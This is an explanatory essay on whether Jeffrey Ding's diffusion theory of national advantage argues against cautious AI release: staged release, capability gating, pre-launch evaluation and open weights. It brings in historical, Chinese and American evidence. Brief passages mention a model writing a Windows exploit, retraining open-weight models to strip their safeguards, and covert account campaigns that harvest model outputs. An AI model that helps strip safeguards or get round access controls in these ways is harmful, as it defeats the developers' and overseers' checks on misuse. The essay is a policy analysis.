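# National advantage through wide AI deployment and the incentives for cautious release

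## The theory, the release practices and the argument that links them

A company that has finished training a new AI model has to decide who may use it and when, and its government has a stake in that decision. Suppose the model writes and repairs software so well that thousands of firms would benefit, and developers in a rival country are a few months behind. The same skill lets users find security holes in other people's software and write code to exploit them. The company can release the model to everyone at once, or it can test the model for longer, start with a small group of customers, or block the dangerous uses.

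Real cases come close to this one. When the US developer Anthropic tested its Mythos model in 2026, the model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On the rival's side, most of the capable models that anyone can download are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that put the leading downloadable models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

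One theory of international competition holds that a country gains more from a new technology by spreading it through its economy than by inventing it first. If that is true of AI, a company that delays releasing a finished model out of caution may reduce the country's gains, because firms cannot use the model in the meantime. Some writers start from the same theory but conclude that there is plenty of time to be careful.

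### Diffusion and national advantage

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the firms, public bodies and people who could use it. Deployment breadth is the extent of AI's diffusion at a given date, meaning how much of an economy uses AI in its ordinary work. A country where every student talks to a chatbot, but where factories and tax offices run as before, has many users but little breadth. The theory concerns adoption at home, but in US policy debates "diffusion" often means the international spread of AI through chip exports and through allies that build on American systems, as Culbreth (2026) points out in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*.

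Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are used in most sectors, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding said that the countries that came to lead in past industrial revolutions had spread such technologies across their whole economies, and had not necessarily monopolised the cutting edge. A general-purpose technology raises productivity in many sectors, which can sustain economic growth for decades, and long-run growth is central to a country's geopolitical and military influence, as Ding argued in an interview with the *South China Morning Post* (2026). The gains arrive only after a long period in which ordinary firms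 adopt the technology.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's innovation capacity, which is its ability to produce new technologies, from its diffusion capacity, which is its ability to spread and use them, whoever invented them. Analysts usually measure innovation capacity by indicators such as research spending and patents. In the newspaper interview, he illustrated diffusion with the example of a breakthrough spreading from a leading laboratory to small and medium-sized businesses in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or in Iowa. Ding limited the claim to economic competition. He told the senators that it may be right to look first at who innovates when considering prestige, control of supply chains or military power.

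Many people in US national security circles hold a competing theory. They picture AI competition as a sprint towards artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, and expect the next few years to decide it. Ding's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025) instead describes an "AI diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line.

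### Training, release and use

Discussions of an AI race often treat three separate events as one: a developer trains a model, the developer releases it to some people or to everyone, and firms and public bodies come to use it widely, perhaps much later.

The developer largely controls the time between training and release, unless a government steps in, but nobody has the same control over adoption lag, the time between a technology's first availability and its wide use. A hospital that wants to use a new model, for example, has to buy access, check the model against privacy rules, connect it to patient records and teach the staff. Ding told the Senate committee that almost all the attention goes to which country will develop the next breakthrough model, and much less to what happens after training.

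Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds the distinction into a mathematical model of release decisions. In one version, each group of users has its own delay between the publication of an AI model and the group's effective use of it, so two groups can download the same file on the same day and start benefiting from it on different dates.

Proposals to slow AI down also target different stages of AI development and release. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, by postponing the training of the next one, so that safety work can keep up. Cautious release applies to a model that is already trained, and changes when, to whom and in what form the developer offers it.

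### Three forms of cautious release

"Cautious release" commonly refers to staged release, capability gating and pre-launch evaluation. Developers often combine these practices, but each delays different things for different people.

Staged release means giving a model to successively larger groups of users over time. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps in 2019. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives two reasons for the practice: the developer has more time to look for faults, and a fault that is found may do less damage because fewer people have the model. Staged release delays the whole model for everyone outside the first groups, including ordinary businesses as well as attackers. When the first group consists of people who protect computer systems, it creates a defender-first window, a period in which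 they can use the model to repair weaknesses before the public has it.

Capability gating means offering a model widely while blocking its dangerous abilities or reserving them for approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a clear example, in which Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in those two fields can apply for Mythos. A firm that wants help with its accounts can therefore use Fable without waiting. Gating delays people who want the reserved abilities, including attackers but also people such as the security engineer of a small company that has not yet passed the vetting.

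Pre-launch evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies tested new models in this way in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. An evaluation delays access for everyone except the company and its testers for as long as the tests and any fixes take.

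The delay is shorter than the developer intends for some actors because they can find a substitute, which is another model or route that gives them a capability comparable to the restricted one. Commey lists several routes open to a state agency or a rich criminal group, including stealing the model, gaining access through intermediaries and using a comparable foreign release. Defenders with few resources often lack these routes.

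### Hosted access and open weights

A developer also has to choose how to provide the model. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and users send requests to it. The developer can watch for misuse, repair a fault for every user at once, and switch the model off. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two models for all users after a US government order, and it restored access by 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

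The alternative is to release a model with open weights. Anyone can then download the numerical parameters that training produced and run the model on suitable hardware. The developer cannot recall the weights after release. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined user may have saved the file or can find it elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. However, open weights also help diffusion. A firm can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and a small developer can adapt it to a minority language that a large company would ignore.

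*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed systems through staged and hosted ones to downloadable and fully open ones. For cautious release, though, the important distinction is whether the developer can withdraw the model. Gating an open-weight model works only until someone removes the gate, and if a staged release ends in open weights, nobody can reverse the last stage. Developers of these models therefore have to rely more on testing before launch. Withdrawing a hosted model stops future use, but it does not undo an attack that somebody has already prepared.

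### The argument for releasing sooner

Ding's own proposals for faster diffusion concern skills and institutions. In the Senate testimony he recommended support for community colleges that train an AI workforce, and field services that help small businesses to adopt AI techniques. He did not propose earlier release dates. To get from the theory to a conclusion about release takes further steps:

1. Deployment breadth determines national advantage.
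2. Cautious release reduces deployment breadth or delays it.
3. Rivals gain from the delay.
4. So states and firms have reason to release sooner and restrict less.

Premise 1 applies Ding's theory to AI but makes a stronger claim than he did, because the word "determines" excludes the exceptions he made for military power and prestige.

Premise 2 covers two effects of cautious release on how widely AI is deployed. Staged release and pre-launch evaluation delay wide deployment, while gating reduces its breadth because firms whose work depends on a blocked ability don't adopt the AI. In both cases, the premise holds only if restrictions at release carry through to actual use.

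Premise 3 is about a country's position relative to its rivals. A delay that held up every country equally would slow growth somewhat in all of them without changing their ranking. A rival gains only if, during the delay, its own firms adopt AI or customers elsewhere settle on its models. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, describes the kind of contrast that makes the premise attractive: Washington debates whether the government should review powerful models before release, while China asks how quickly it can embed AI in production.

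The conclusion covers both states and firms, but their motives differ. States care about national position, while firms care about sales and investors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors may value a firm less if the government can delay its best products.

Parts of the argument are common in Washington. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) comes close to premises 2 and 3 when he writes that model development cycles often last months, that timing matters in a competitive global market, and that foreign competitors would face fewer constraints than US firms. He opposes a legal duty to obtain government approval rather than cautious release as a whole, and he supports more money for government evaluation of frontier models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, came close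 to the argument's conclusion in June 2026, when he warned against departing from the pro-innovation strategy that Trump had laid out a year earlier for winning the AI race.

Neither Castro nor Sacks bases the case on diffusion. People who believe in a sprint to artificial general intelligence can also want fast release, because they think the first country to get there wins. The argument from deployment breadth would push even people who reject the sprint toward fast release, so it deserves separate treatment.

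The argument is also more modest than some of the rhetoric around it. Its four steps give only a reason for speed, which other reasons may outweigh. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises a stronger view, the "Regulation Sacrifice" narrative, which holds that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, nonetheless includes competition of this kind among its risks, because developers or states that hurry to deploy AI for advantage become more likely to release unsafe systems.

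### Harm, confidence and the length of the contest

The argument leaves out two things. The first is that wider deployment can also increase harm. More users means more accidents, and easy public access brings in attackers who would never have stolen a model or trained their own. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, therefore describes the long competition as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from using AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If net benefit is what makes a country stronger, premise 1 is based on the wrong quantity, and the country with the broadest deployment could still fall behind.

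The other omission is that people and firms may use a technology less when they do not trust it. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse, malfunctions and wider disruption "can erode trust and impede adoption". Cautious release might therefore widen adoption later, in which case premise 2 would be wrong about the direction of the effect for at least part of the period.

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. If the contest lasts for decades, it leaves more time for care than a sprint would. Three months of testing is less than one per cent of a diffusion process that takes thirty years. Jackson adds that resilience and risk management could be a source of advantage. An essay in Lawfare criticises the race metaphor, arguing that it rewards speed over caution and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market.

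Ding told the Senate committee in 2023 that claims that US regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". He reasoned that the US lead should last, and at the time he and two co-authors estimated that Chinese language models were years behind their international competitors. A lead of months would be weaker support for his remark, but the point about the length of the contest does not depend on the size of the lead.

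Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes a camp of "marathoners" who believe adoption will prove decisive, and writes that even in their scenario "speed is still important". Someone who accepts premise 1 could therefore favor either fast or cautious release. Much depends on whether a country makes up a few months lost at the start or falls further behind as its rival's firms learn and invest.

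## Whether wide deployment determines national advantage

Premise 1 is that deployment breadth determines national advantage. The best evidence for it, Ding's history of earlier industrial revolutions, supports the weaker claim that among countries that are already large and technically advanced, the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely has tended to pull ahead in productivity over several decades. Whether AI will follow this pattern depends partly on how much AI can speed up its own development.

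### From a new technology to national power

In Ding's theory, the causal chain starts with the appearance of a general-purpose technology. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he named the steam engine, electricity and the computer as the usual examples. He put AI in the same class but left out electric vehicles, because advances in AI will change the electric vehicle industry, whereas better electric vehicles do little for AI. Patent citations give a rough measure of how widely a technology is used. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents, which suggests that inventors in many industries are building on machine learning.

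No country can monopolise a field as broad as electricity or AI, so several advanced countries acquire the technology. They differ in how well they can use it. Firms have to reorganise around it, which takes work. American factories at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The productivity gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

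Thousands of firms can make changes like that only if ordinary engineers know how. Ding therefore emphasizes what he calls skill infrastructure most, meaning the schools and training systems that give more people the relevant engineering skills. An engineering discipline turns the know-how of a few firms into standard methods that others can learn. Ding accepts that trade openness and institutions for technology transfer also matter, but he concentrates on skills because he thinks they contribute to everything else.

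Countries' productivity then diverges. A country with a broad skill base adopts the technology in most sectors and grows faster for decades, while a country with a narrow one may have a few outstanding industries but a slow economy overall. To link growth to power, Ding relies on the historian Paul Kennedy. In another interview, ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he summarised Kennedy's finding that countries achieve economic leadership first and then translate it into military and geopolitical influence.

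### The leading-sector alternative

Ding argued against an older theory, which he calls leading-sector theory. According to that theory, a country rises by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in Britain or chemicals in Germany. In the ECIPE interview, he described four differences between leading-sector theory and his own.

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion of a general-purpose technology |
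|---|---|---|
| When the technology shifts the balance | Almost immediately, as the new industry grows | After decades, once other industries have adapted |
| Where a country gains its advantage | In inventing or first commercialising | In adopting across the whole economy |
| Where growth occurs | In one or two industries | In many industries |
| What a government should build | Elite research, with protection against leaks | Broad technical education |

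Which of these views is right affects who would lose most from a late release. If leading sectors determine national advantage, a country that holds back an AI model loses mainly through its AI companies, which forgo sales and may lose their market position. If Ding is right, most of the loss falls on the other industries that could have used the model.

### Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan

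Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, follows economic historians who credit Britain's rise in the First Industrial Revolution, from roughly 1780 to 1840, more to the use of iron machinery across many kinds of work than to leading sectors. Britain had James Watt, the spinning jenny and a booming cotton industry, but France also produced major inventions, and Britain's rivals had better higher education for expert engineers. Britain's strength was the number of people with a working knowledge of mechanics, which many picked up at mechanics' institutes and evening lectures. Others explain Britain's rise by its coal. Ding answers that the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off, but used the machines less.

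Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated chemicals, then the most science-based industry, and the best American chemistry students went to German universities for their doctorates. But the United States overtook Britain in productivity, and Germany never did. American firms used machine tools, which cut metal into interchangeable parts, in almost every branch of industry, although they did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American manufacturing had more than twice as much installed horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing. In chemicals, American universities such as MIT turned processes like crystallisation into a general discipline of chemical engineering, which makers of glass, food and petroleum products used. This case separates the two theories most cleanly of all Ding's cases, because the leader in invention and the leader in productivity were different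 countries.

Japan is the case in which an expected change of economic leadership did not happen. In the 1980s its companies led the world in consumer electronics, and many observers expected its economy to overtake the American one. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread faster through the US economy, especially in services. He also contrasts Japan's education ministry, which tried to control software engineering teaching centrally, with American universities, which set their own courses.

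In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate with Ding about his book, David Kang thinks that Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was too small and its governments put off economic reform. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level, and its total output at 71 per cent. These figures show that Japan was a serious contender, but not that slow computerisation, rather than the lack of reform, stopped it.

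The Soviet Union invented much new technology but spread little of it. Ding calls this a diffusion deficit, and argues that Western analysts overestimated Soviet technology because they judged it by what Soviet scientists could produce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) quotes a 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment, which found that the average technology in use lagged behind the West in every major branch of Soviet industry. The Soviet case supports the claim that invention alone does not sustain a country's rise. But the planned economy had many other problems, so the case is weaker evidence of how much diffusion contributes where markets work.

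### China and the United States

In his testimony to the Senate committee, Ding argued that China had a diffusion deficit too. He used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of these into measures of innovation capacity, such as research spending by a country's top three firms, and measures of diffusion capacity, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks, so a lower number is better.

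| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The United States and China had almost the same average rank on innovation, but China ranked about 20 places lower on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, though the gap for the United States was less than half the size of China's. Average ranks are a crude measure because they do not show how large the underlying differences between countries are. The result also depends on how Ding grouped the indicators.

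He backed the comparison with other figures. In 2018 the average cloud computing adoption rate among American firms was over 85 per cent, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. In the journal article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) makes the general case for giving diffusion more weight in such assessments.

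All these figures predate ChatGPT, and some are out of date. In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* reports that China led the world in installing them in 2025, and describes "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States has fallen behind in physical industries such as manufacturing but still excels in software. Stimson's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI at scale, and cites factories, ports, power grids and hospitals as examples.

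Chinese policy has pushed in this direction. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, there is little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an American breakthrough to artificial general intelligence as a serious medium-term threat, and its AI policy arguably endorses the marathon view of the competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes Chinese developers' different path partly to the constraints on their industry.

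Robot counts and announcements of new systems are weak evidence of wide AI deployment. China's manufacturing sector is so large that it can install the most robots even if its typical firm is not highly automated, and many industrial robots use little AI. Ding told the ECIPE interviewer that some claims that Chinese hospitals had integrated the DeepSeek model were "really just a publicity stunt". He distinguishes such claims from intensive adoption, in which an organisation changes how it works. However, his own data are too old to show that the United States still leads.

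It is therefore unclear which country now spreads AI faster, and the answer may differ by sector. If China leads in factories while American firms lead in software and services, Japan's experience suggests that the lead in factories may not be decisive. Ding drew that parallel in 2024, when he said that China might have some impressive sectors, such as electric vehicles, and others that lag. Productivity statistics will not show which country is ahead any time soon. Ding does not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it earliest.

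### The testimony on regulation

Ding told the senators that US regulation would not let China race ahead, but this claim depended on his view of the American lead in 2023. Chinese laboratories were following methods that Western ones had pioneered, had less high-quality text in Chinese to train on, and relied on foreign chips. Of the Chinese language models that he and a co-author examined, 17 used chips from the American company NVIDIA, and only three used chips made in China.

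Some of that support has weakened. By the end of 2024, Ding himself said that the shortage of data had eased a little because Chinese laboratories were training on English text as well as Chinese. Kahl and Mitre put the top Chinese models only months behind in 2025. But Ding's reasons also included the regulation of Chinese developers, which is easy to forget in debates about American rules. In the New Bazaar interview, he said that censorship had been a very heavy burden on them, because they have to stop a language model from producing politically sensitive text when nobody can fully predict its output.

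The marathon argument in the 2025 paper for RAND does not depend on a large lead. Most of the paper is about how the United States could carry out a national strategy for AI diffusion. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) takes a similar view of the contest but still calls for moving "with urgency".

### Economic growth and other kinds of power

Ding describes his question as narrow. He asks how technology drove a country's rise in cases where it did, and he leaves aside other reasons great powers rise and fall. He is explaining long-run productivity. Growth eventually increases military strength, as American industry did in the two world wars, but a new weapon can shift the military balance much sooner. That is a reason for the exception he made for military power, though he also told the senators that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to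 adopt it throughout its branches.

Kahl and Mitre divide the competition between the United States and China into five races:

1. to innovate, with artificial general intelligence as the usual goal;
2. to integrate AI into military and intelligence organisations;
3. to integrate AI into the economy while managing disruption;
4. to shape the global system of chips, data centres, models and standards that other countries use;
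5. the race to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners on safety, and which both countries should avoid.

Deployment breadth directly measures success only in the third race. Wide deployment may help in the first and fourth, since a large home market gives developers revenue and experience. It does little for the second unless armed forces can use civilian experience, and Kahl and Mitre think that slow procurement and a resistant culture hold American agencies back. Rushing to deploy widely could make the fifth race worse.

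Jackson uses the same division, which he calls the AI pentathlon, and includes Ding's marathon in it, but changes the theory somewhat. He puts the sprint to advanced AI first, and the marathon of adopting it starts when the sprint ends. This version leaves more room than Ding's for a country to gain from reaching the most capable models early, though Jackson also thinks a country that lost the sprint could later overtake the winner by managing the risks better.

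### How much a few cases can prove

The theory rests on a small sample of three industrial revolutions and a handful of great powers. In the roundtable, Drezner complains that it is useful only in retrospect, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Some 20 years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. Ding concedes that perfect forecasts are impossible but points to methods that give an early indication. Sergio Petralia, for instance, counts how many technological classes appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary.

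Wei and Solingen raise a similar problem about skills. Ding does not specify in advance which institutions make a skill base effective, so a reader could treat the spread of a technology in a country as proof that its institutions were good. Ding admits the gap but says the institutions have changed too much for a fixed description, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, while their function of widening engineering knowledge has stayed the same. That is a fair answer for a historian, but it does little to help a government judge whether its present schools are the right ones for AI.

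One chapter of the book goes beyond the great powers, using statistics from many countries to examine software engineering skills and the spread of computers. This strengthens the theory's claim that skills lead to diffusion, but its claim that diffusion leads to leadership among great powers still rests on the historical cases. Ding also cites the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting did. Her result fits his theory, but it concerns productivity, not the ranking of great powers.

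Cause and effect may also run the other way. Wei and Solingen ask whether geopolitical ambition drives diffusion and whether wars speed it up. They also point out that the countries best at diffusion do not always become dominant. A small country can use AI in every office and remain small, so wide deployment at best multiplies the advantages of an already large economy, and nothing in the cases suggests that it could replace them.

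### Knowledge that crosses borders

National advantage is hard to keep if the technology and its benefits leak abroad. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks faster than most other knowledge. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. Anthropic has also documented covert campaigns in which three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, which they could use to train their own models.

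This evidence weakens leading-sector theory more than Ding's theory, because leading-sector theory holds that countries compete for a monopoly on innovation. Ding expects knowledge to leak across borders, and he told the senators that, by one estimate, 93 per cent of productivity gains in a group of high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. His theory depends on whether the ability to use a technology spreads as easily as the knowledge of how to build it.

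In the ECIPE interview, Ding cited a 2015 study in which Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that new technologies were reaching the leading firms of different countries faster than before, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies had grown. A new technique might reach a large company in Shanghai within months but take years to reach a small supplier in the same city. If AI spreads the same way, differences in domestic skills and institutions will continue to set countries apart even when they all have access to good models.

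AI might be easier to adopt than earlier technologies, because anyone who can write a clear request can get some use out of a language model. When the New Bazaar interviewer suggested this, Ding agreed that the skills needed for AI might have as much to do with communication as with engineering. In that case, the number of universities that can train AI engineers, one of his main indicators of the American advantage, would be less useful for predicting the future. The experience firms gain by reorganising their work around AI should be harder to copy than a model. Arbel and Tokson note that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where much of the knowledge is tacit and tied to manufacturing.

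### AI that does AI research

In Ding's theory, a technology changes the balance of power when thousands of ordinary firms adopt it. The most serious challenge to premise 1 is that AI might change the balance without wide adoption, through recursive self-improvement. If a laboratory's models can do most of the work of designing better models, and the better models do that work faster still, a lead of a few months could grow until rivals cannot close it. The leading country might then gain overwhelming military or scientific capabilities while most of its firms work as before.

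Ding called it a conjecture in 2024 and replied that putting AI to commercial use would remain messy, because companies would still have to reorganise and have people monitor the systems. His answer is persuasive about hospitals and factories, but it does not cover a developer or government that keeps its best system to itself and uses it for research, cyber operations or weapons design.

Since then AI has taken over a growing share of the research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under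 human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AI models do worse on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and in research the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts.

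Even if research were fully automated, a short lead would be decisive only if each improvement sped up the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and because chips and electricity will limit progress. A rival a few months behind would also enter the same cycle a few months later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities, and automated researchers would work on improving algorithms. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and automated researchers need it to run their experiments.

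The leaders have not clearly pulled away from their competitors so far. DeepSeek took four months to release a competitor to o1, and in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. These are different measures, and neither includes the models laboratories keep for internal use, where a growing lead would appear first.

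If a short lead became decisive, premise 1 would be false and this reason for releasing models early would no longer hold. A developer can use a finished model for its own research without offering it to anyone. Competitors can also learn from a release which approach to copy, as they did with o1. The developer would still want customer revenue to pay for chips, but that reason for early release has little to do with how widely the rest of the economy uses AI.

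## How long general-purpose technologies take to spread

Holding back a finished model for three months delays the earliest date firms can use it by three months. Whether it delays wide use by as much depends on what firms spend their time on after a release. In the best-studied case, electricity, many firms spent decades waiting for a good time to rebuild their factories. AI needs little new equipment, so firms have been able to try it quickly, but surveys from 2026 suggest that most still use it lightly.

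### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American manufacturers saw no large gain in productivity until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a pause of about three decades in which manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was more than 5 per cent. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions cannot explain the change.

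The delay occurred mainly because manufacturers already had working factories, and scrapping the old shafts and belts was unprofitable. Many owners compromised with group drive, in which one electric motor turned a shorter shaft for several machines. Many firms switched to unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, when they built new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s.

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor, saved some energy, but most of its value came from changes in how factories were built and run. Walls no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey structure. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and materials moved through the plant faster. Electricians could also change the wiring in one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the whole changeover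 between 1880 and 1930.

David and Wright attribute the surge to cheaper power and more expensive labour as well as factory design. Power became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built large stations and joined them into regional networks, partly thanks to their escape from regulation by town governments. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Labour became expensive when mass immigration from Europe ended. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. Forty years is therefore a poor rule of thumb for other technologies. But motors were on sale for most of that time, and many owners lacked a reason to replace a factory that still worked.

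### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. They call this delay the "adoption lag", but "arrival lag" would be clearer, because it ends when the technology reaches a country, which may be long before most firms there use it.

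They could not simply look up arrival dates, which are missing for most countries. They estimated them from the shape of the curve that a technology follows as it spreads. In a simplified form, the curve for one technology in one country is:

log of use = a + b × year + c × log(years since invention − arrival lag)

The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens. Ten years after arrival it grows by about c/10 a year, and after fifty years by c/50. If the number of telephones in a country is growing very fast but slowing down sharply, telephones probably arrived recently, while slow and steady growth means they have probably been there for a long time. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) report that the method gave plausible and precise results for about two thirds of the 1,278 pairs of technology and country. The lags had a standard deviation of 39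 years, and differences between technologies explained three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Newer technologies arrived faster, a trend that began long before computers.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived. In the equation, higher intensity lifts the whole curve through the constant a, without changing its bend. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in arrival dates but fell further behind in intensity. They estimate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, and that most of this effect in the twentieth century came from intensity.

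Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, updated the data to include mobile networks and green energy. The arrival lag averaged 41 years across 31 technologies, but a technology invented a century after another had a lag about two thirds shorter.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average arrival lag, in years | Intensity of use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
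|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The internet reached the countries in the sample after six years on average, yet developing economies used it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. The data for mobile networks count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it, so 4G may only appear to be an exception. Solar power shows that a recent invention can still spread slowly, but the measured delay depends heavily on the starting date, which Fink and colleagues set at the first silicon solar cell. Measuring AI's spread from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, rather than from the transformer design in 2017, would make it look five years faster.

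These studies compare rich countries with poor ones, so they provide little evidence about two technological leaders. Advanced economies typically adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, so the 41-year average is far too long a forecast for the United States. The distinction between when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively the country uses it is more useful than the average. A late release delays arrival, but history suggests countries have come to differ more in intensity of use.

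### The productivity J-curve

The gains from a new technology can be slow to appear in productivity statistics even when firms use it well. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this delay to the spending that comes first. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign processes, train people and develop new products. This spending creates intangible assets that national accounts mostly don't record.

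Statisticians calculate productivity growth as whatever is left of the growth in output once they have subtracted the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Labour has not changed, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the firm has produced valuable know-how that nobody counts as output. A year later all 100 employees are back at work and produce $11 million, so measured productivity rises by 22 per cent. Part of that rise is a return on the know-how, which nobody counted as capital either. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, and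 the error follows a J-shaped curve that dips and then rises.

The economists used stock prices to estimate the hidden assets. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, part of the difference may be know-how that came with its investment in technology. In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level when such assets for computer hardware and software are counted.

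Weak productivity figures are equally consistent with a country being in the early dip the theory predicts and with its firms having bought technology that does not help them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that the promise of recent technology is unfounded. Telling the two apart requires following individual firms over time.

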